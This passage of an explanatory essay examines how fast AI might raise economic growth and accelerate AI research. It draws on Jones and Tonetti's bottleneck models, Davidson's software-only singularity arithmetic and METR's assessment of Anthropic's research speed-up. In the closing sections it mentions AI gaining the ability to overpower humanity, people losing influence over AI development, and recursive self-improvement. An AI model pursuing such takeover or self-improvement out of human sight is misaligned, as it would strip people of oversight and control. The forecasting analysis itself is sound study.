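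These are one-off gains from a fixed set of tasks. Growth accelerates if the set keeps expanding, and historical estimates support this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth in the private business sector would not have occurred. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. Either figure would be a reason not to forecast decades ahead from one year's exposure scores. But both depend on using an AI model to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a method Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

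An earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in theory that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but that growth can become explosive if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate two scenarios to put dates on these possibilities. In the first, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need a person, incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, meaning that nothing limits growth any longer.

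Weak links delay the acceleration in both versions, because output can't take off until nearly all of them have gone. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these constraints. Another blog, Bayesian Investor (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The two sides could agree on every formula above and still disagree by decades about when growth will accelerate, because the formulas don't specify when AI will be able to do tasks such as wiring a house.

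### A shorter route through AI research

The whole economy can take off only if hospitals, builders, insurers and many other organizations change how they work. AI research could accelerate much sooner, because only a handful of companies have to reorganize. Their staff build the AI tools, already work on computers, and have the strongest reason of anyone to use AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest-spending researchers at OpenAI run coding agents that cost up to $23,000 a day.

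Electrification is a weaker guide to this route, since an AI company has no line shafts to replace. Davidson expects only short delays before developers use new AI in their own research, because no customers have to trust it and fewer regulations apply. The comparison still holds in one respect, because researchers test ideas by running experiments in data centres, which need chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity.

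The strongest version of the argument is that software could improve itself on the chips companies already have. Davidson called this a software-only singularity and thought it more likely than not once AI can do all cognitive tasks. Forethought, a research organization, later made a more detailed case for it, to which Davidson contributed.

The argument depends on how much progress researchers get for their effort. Davidson estimates from shaky historical data that each doubling of the total research done has produced about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take just under six months. If the figure were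 below 1 instead of 1.25, each doubling would take longer than the last.

This calculation leaves out the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power gives only 3.5 times as much progress, because people and agents have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If the earlier calculation includes this limit, the doublings slow down instead of speeding up. Each takes about 19 percent longer than the one before, and ten take about two years.

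The limit disappears again if more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more useful experiments. That is plausible for small tests, but much less so if researchers can learn what they need only from full-size training runs that take months. The two formulas also fit together only roughly, because companies were adding computing power during the years Davidson used to estimate the 1.25. The calculation still shows that modest changes in uncertain numbers determine whether there is an explosion at all. Davidson acknowledges that experiments could slow progress but still expects AI to go from matching people to far surpassing them in less than a year.

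In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy and relatively little from automating research. One of their reasons is that an AI able to do everything a researcher does could do most other jobs too. *GATE* fits this view, since the current version doesn't include AI automating the research that raises productivity in other industries.

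The two sides disagree mainly about which exposure scores to use. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a forecaster needs scores for the whole economy and has to account for every delay in reorganizing it, but if Forethought is right, the tasks of a few thousand researchers matter most, at least at first.

### Anthropic's research speed

The second route is easier to test, because AI companies already use AI heavily. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

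Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is only 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

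METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from what it uses to train its main models. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

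Greenblatt's formula shows why. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would raise it by 46 percent, so the rest depends on the extra chips. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for a takeoff forecast because companies can copy an AI researcher in seconds, while someone has to manufacture and power every chip. One could still credit AI with the whole doubling if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster.

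Whatever the exact share, this is much stronger evidence of acceleration than anything in the productivity statistics, but it has two serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even those who saw it thought much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The measured progress is also mostly on tasks with clear answers, which are more like drafting a standard letter than deciding how to treat a persistent cough.

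METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI largely by itself, less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, since it starts from about a year of data with an error range of 1.3 to 3.

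### Why uneven success limits the speed-up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the time at writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

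A forecaster could turn the 46 percent into a speed-up by assuming that agents' successes take no human time and that people redo every failure. Researchers would then finish these tasks in 54 percent of the original time, or 1.9 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but mostly by coincidence. The two companies measured different things, and the tasks exclude anything that takes a person a week.

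The average also hides the limit. Suppose a project needs equal hours of checking training runs and writing inference code:

| Success at checking runs | Success at inference code | Human time left | Speed of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25% | 48% | 2.1× |
| 100% | 25% | 37.5% | 2.7× |
| 79% | 79% | 21% | 4.8× |

Making the agents perfect at the easier task brings the project to only 2.7 times its original speed, and it can't go any faster until they get better at inference code. Raising their weaker skill to the level of the stronger one speeds up the project far more. People also have to instruct the agents and check their work. If this takes a tenth of a task's normal time, the speed in the first row falls from 2.1 to 1.7.

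Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same limit to coding, assuming that researchers' other work is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The bottleneck may be less strict, for example if researchers can make up for fewer good ideas by testing many mediocre ones.

Adding up tasks can also produce too low an estimate here, as it did for hospital orders. A forecaster would measure the task of checking a training run by the minutes a researcher spends on it. But an agent can watch every run overnight and stop a broken one, saving hours on thousands of chips. If computing power for experiments is the main constraint, that chip time could be worth more than all the researcher's minutes. Researchers can also choose projects that suit the agents, as an insurer can put AI's steps next to each other. A success rate measured on this year's mix of tasks leaves out both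 gains, along with any new bottlenecks that appear once the agents do most of the work.

### When GDP is the wrong instrument

Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent a year, but decided against it because AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks kept GDP almost flat. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2020 that GDP is a poor signal for this reason. People could lose the chance to influence how AI develops well before growth looks unusual.

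When weak links limit production, GDP is a poor measure of AI capability. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making software production ten times as productive raises US output by about 1.8 percent, and making it infinitely productive raises output by 2.0 percent. Even perfect GDP figures would barely distinguish these cases, although they involve very different AI systems. Delays in reorganization make the figures even less informative. Davidson expects the gap between AI adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy and AI being able to overpower humanity to be much shorter than the model predicts, and thinks AI might even gain that ability before it adds the $10 trillion.

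AI could also cause harm before it raises growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the same weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can stop everything that depends on it. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering adds little to GDP if everything else stays the same, but someone could use it to break into the financial system.

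Some people expect an intelligence explosion without explosive GDP growth. An essay from FAI, an American think tank, argues that the economy as it now works lacks the resources for such growth, but it also predicts an intelligence explosion and a radically different world. These views are consistent, but a forecaster who tracked only GDP could not test the second.

GDP can mislead in the other direction too, since spending on data centres raises it even if nobody uses them. It is still the right measure for some claims. If someone predicts that AI will make the average person twice as rich by 2035, output per person has to rise for the prediction to come true, and high benchmark scores can't show that it has. Christiano also defines a slow takeoff in terms of output, so only output can show whether one has happened.

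For claims about AI research, a forecaster needs measures closer to the work, such as how fast models improve for a given amount of computing power and how often agents succeed at the tasks they are worst at. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The companies with the best data also have a commercial reason to keep it private, as Anthropic's redactions show.
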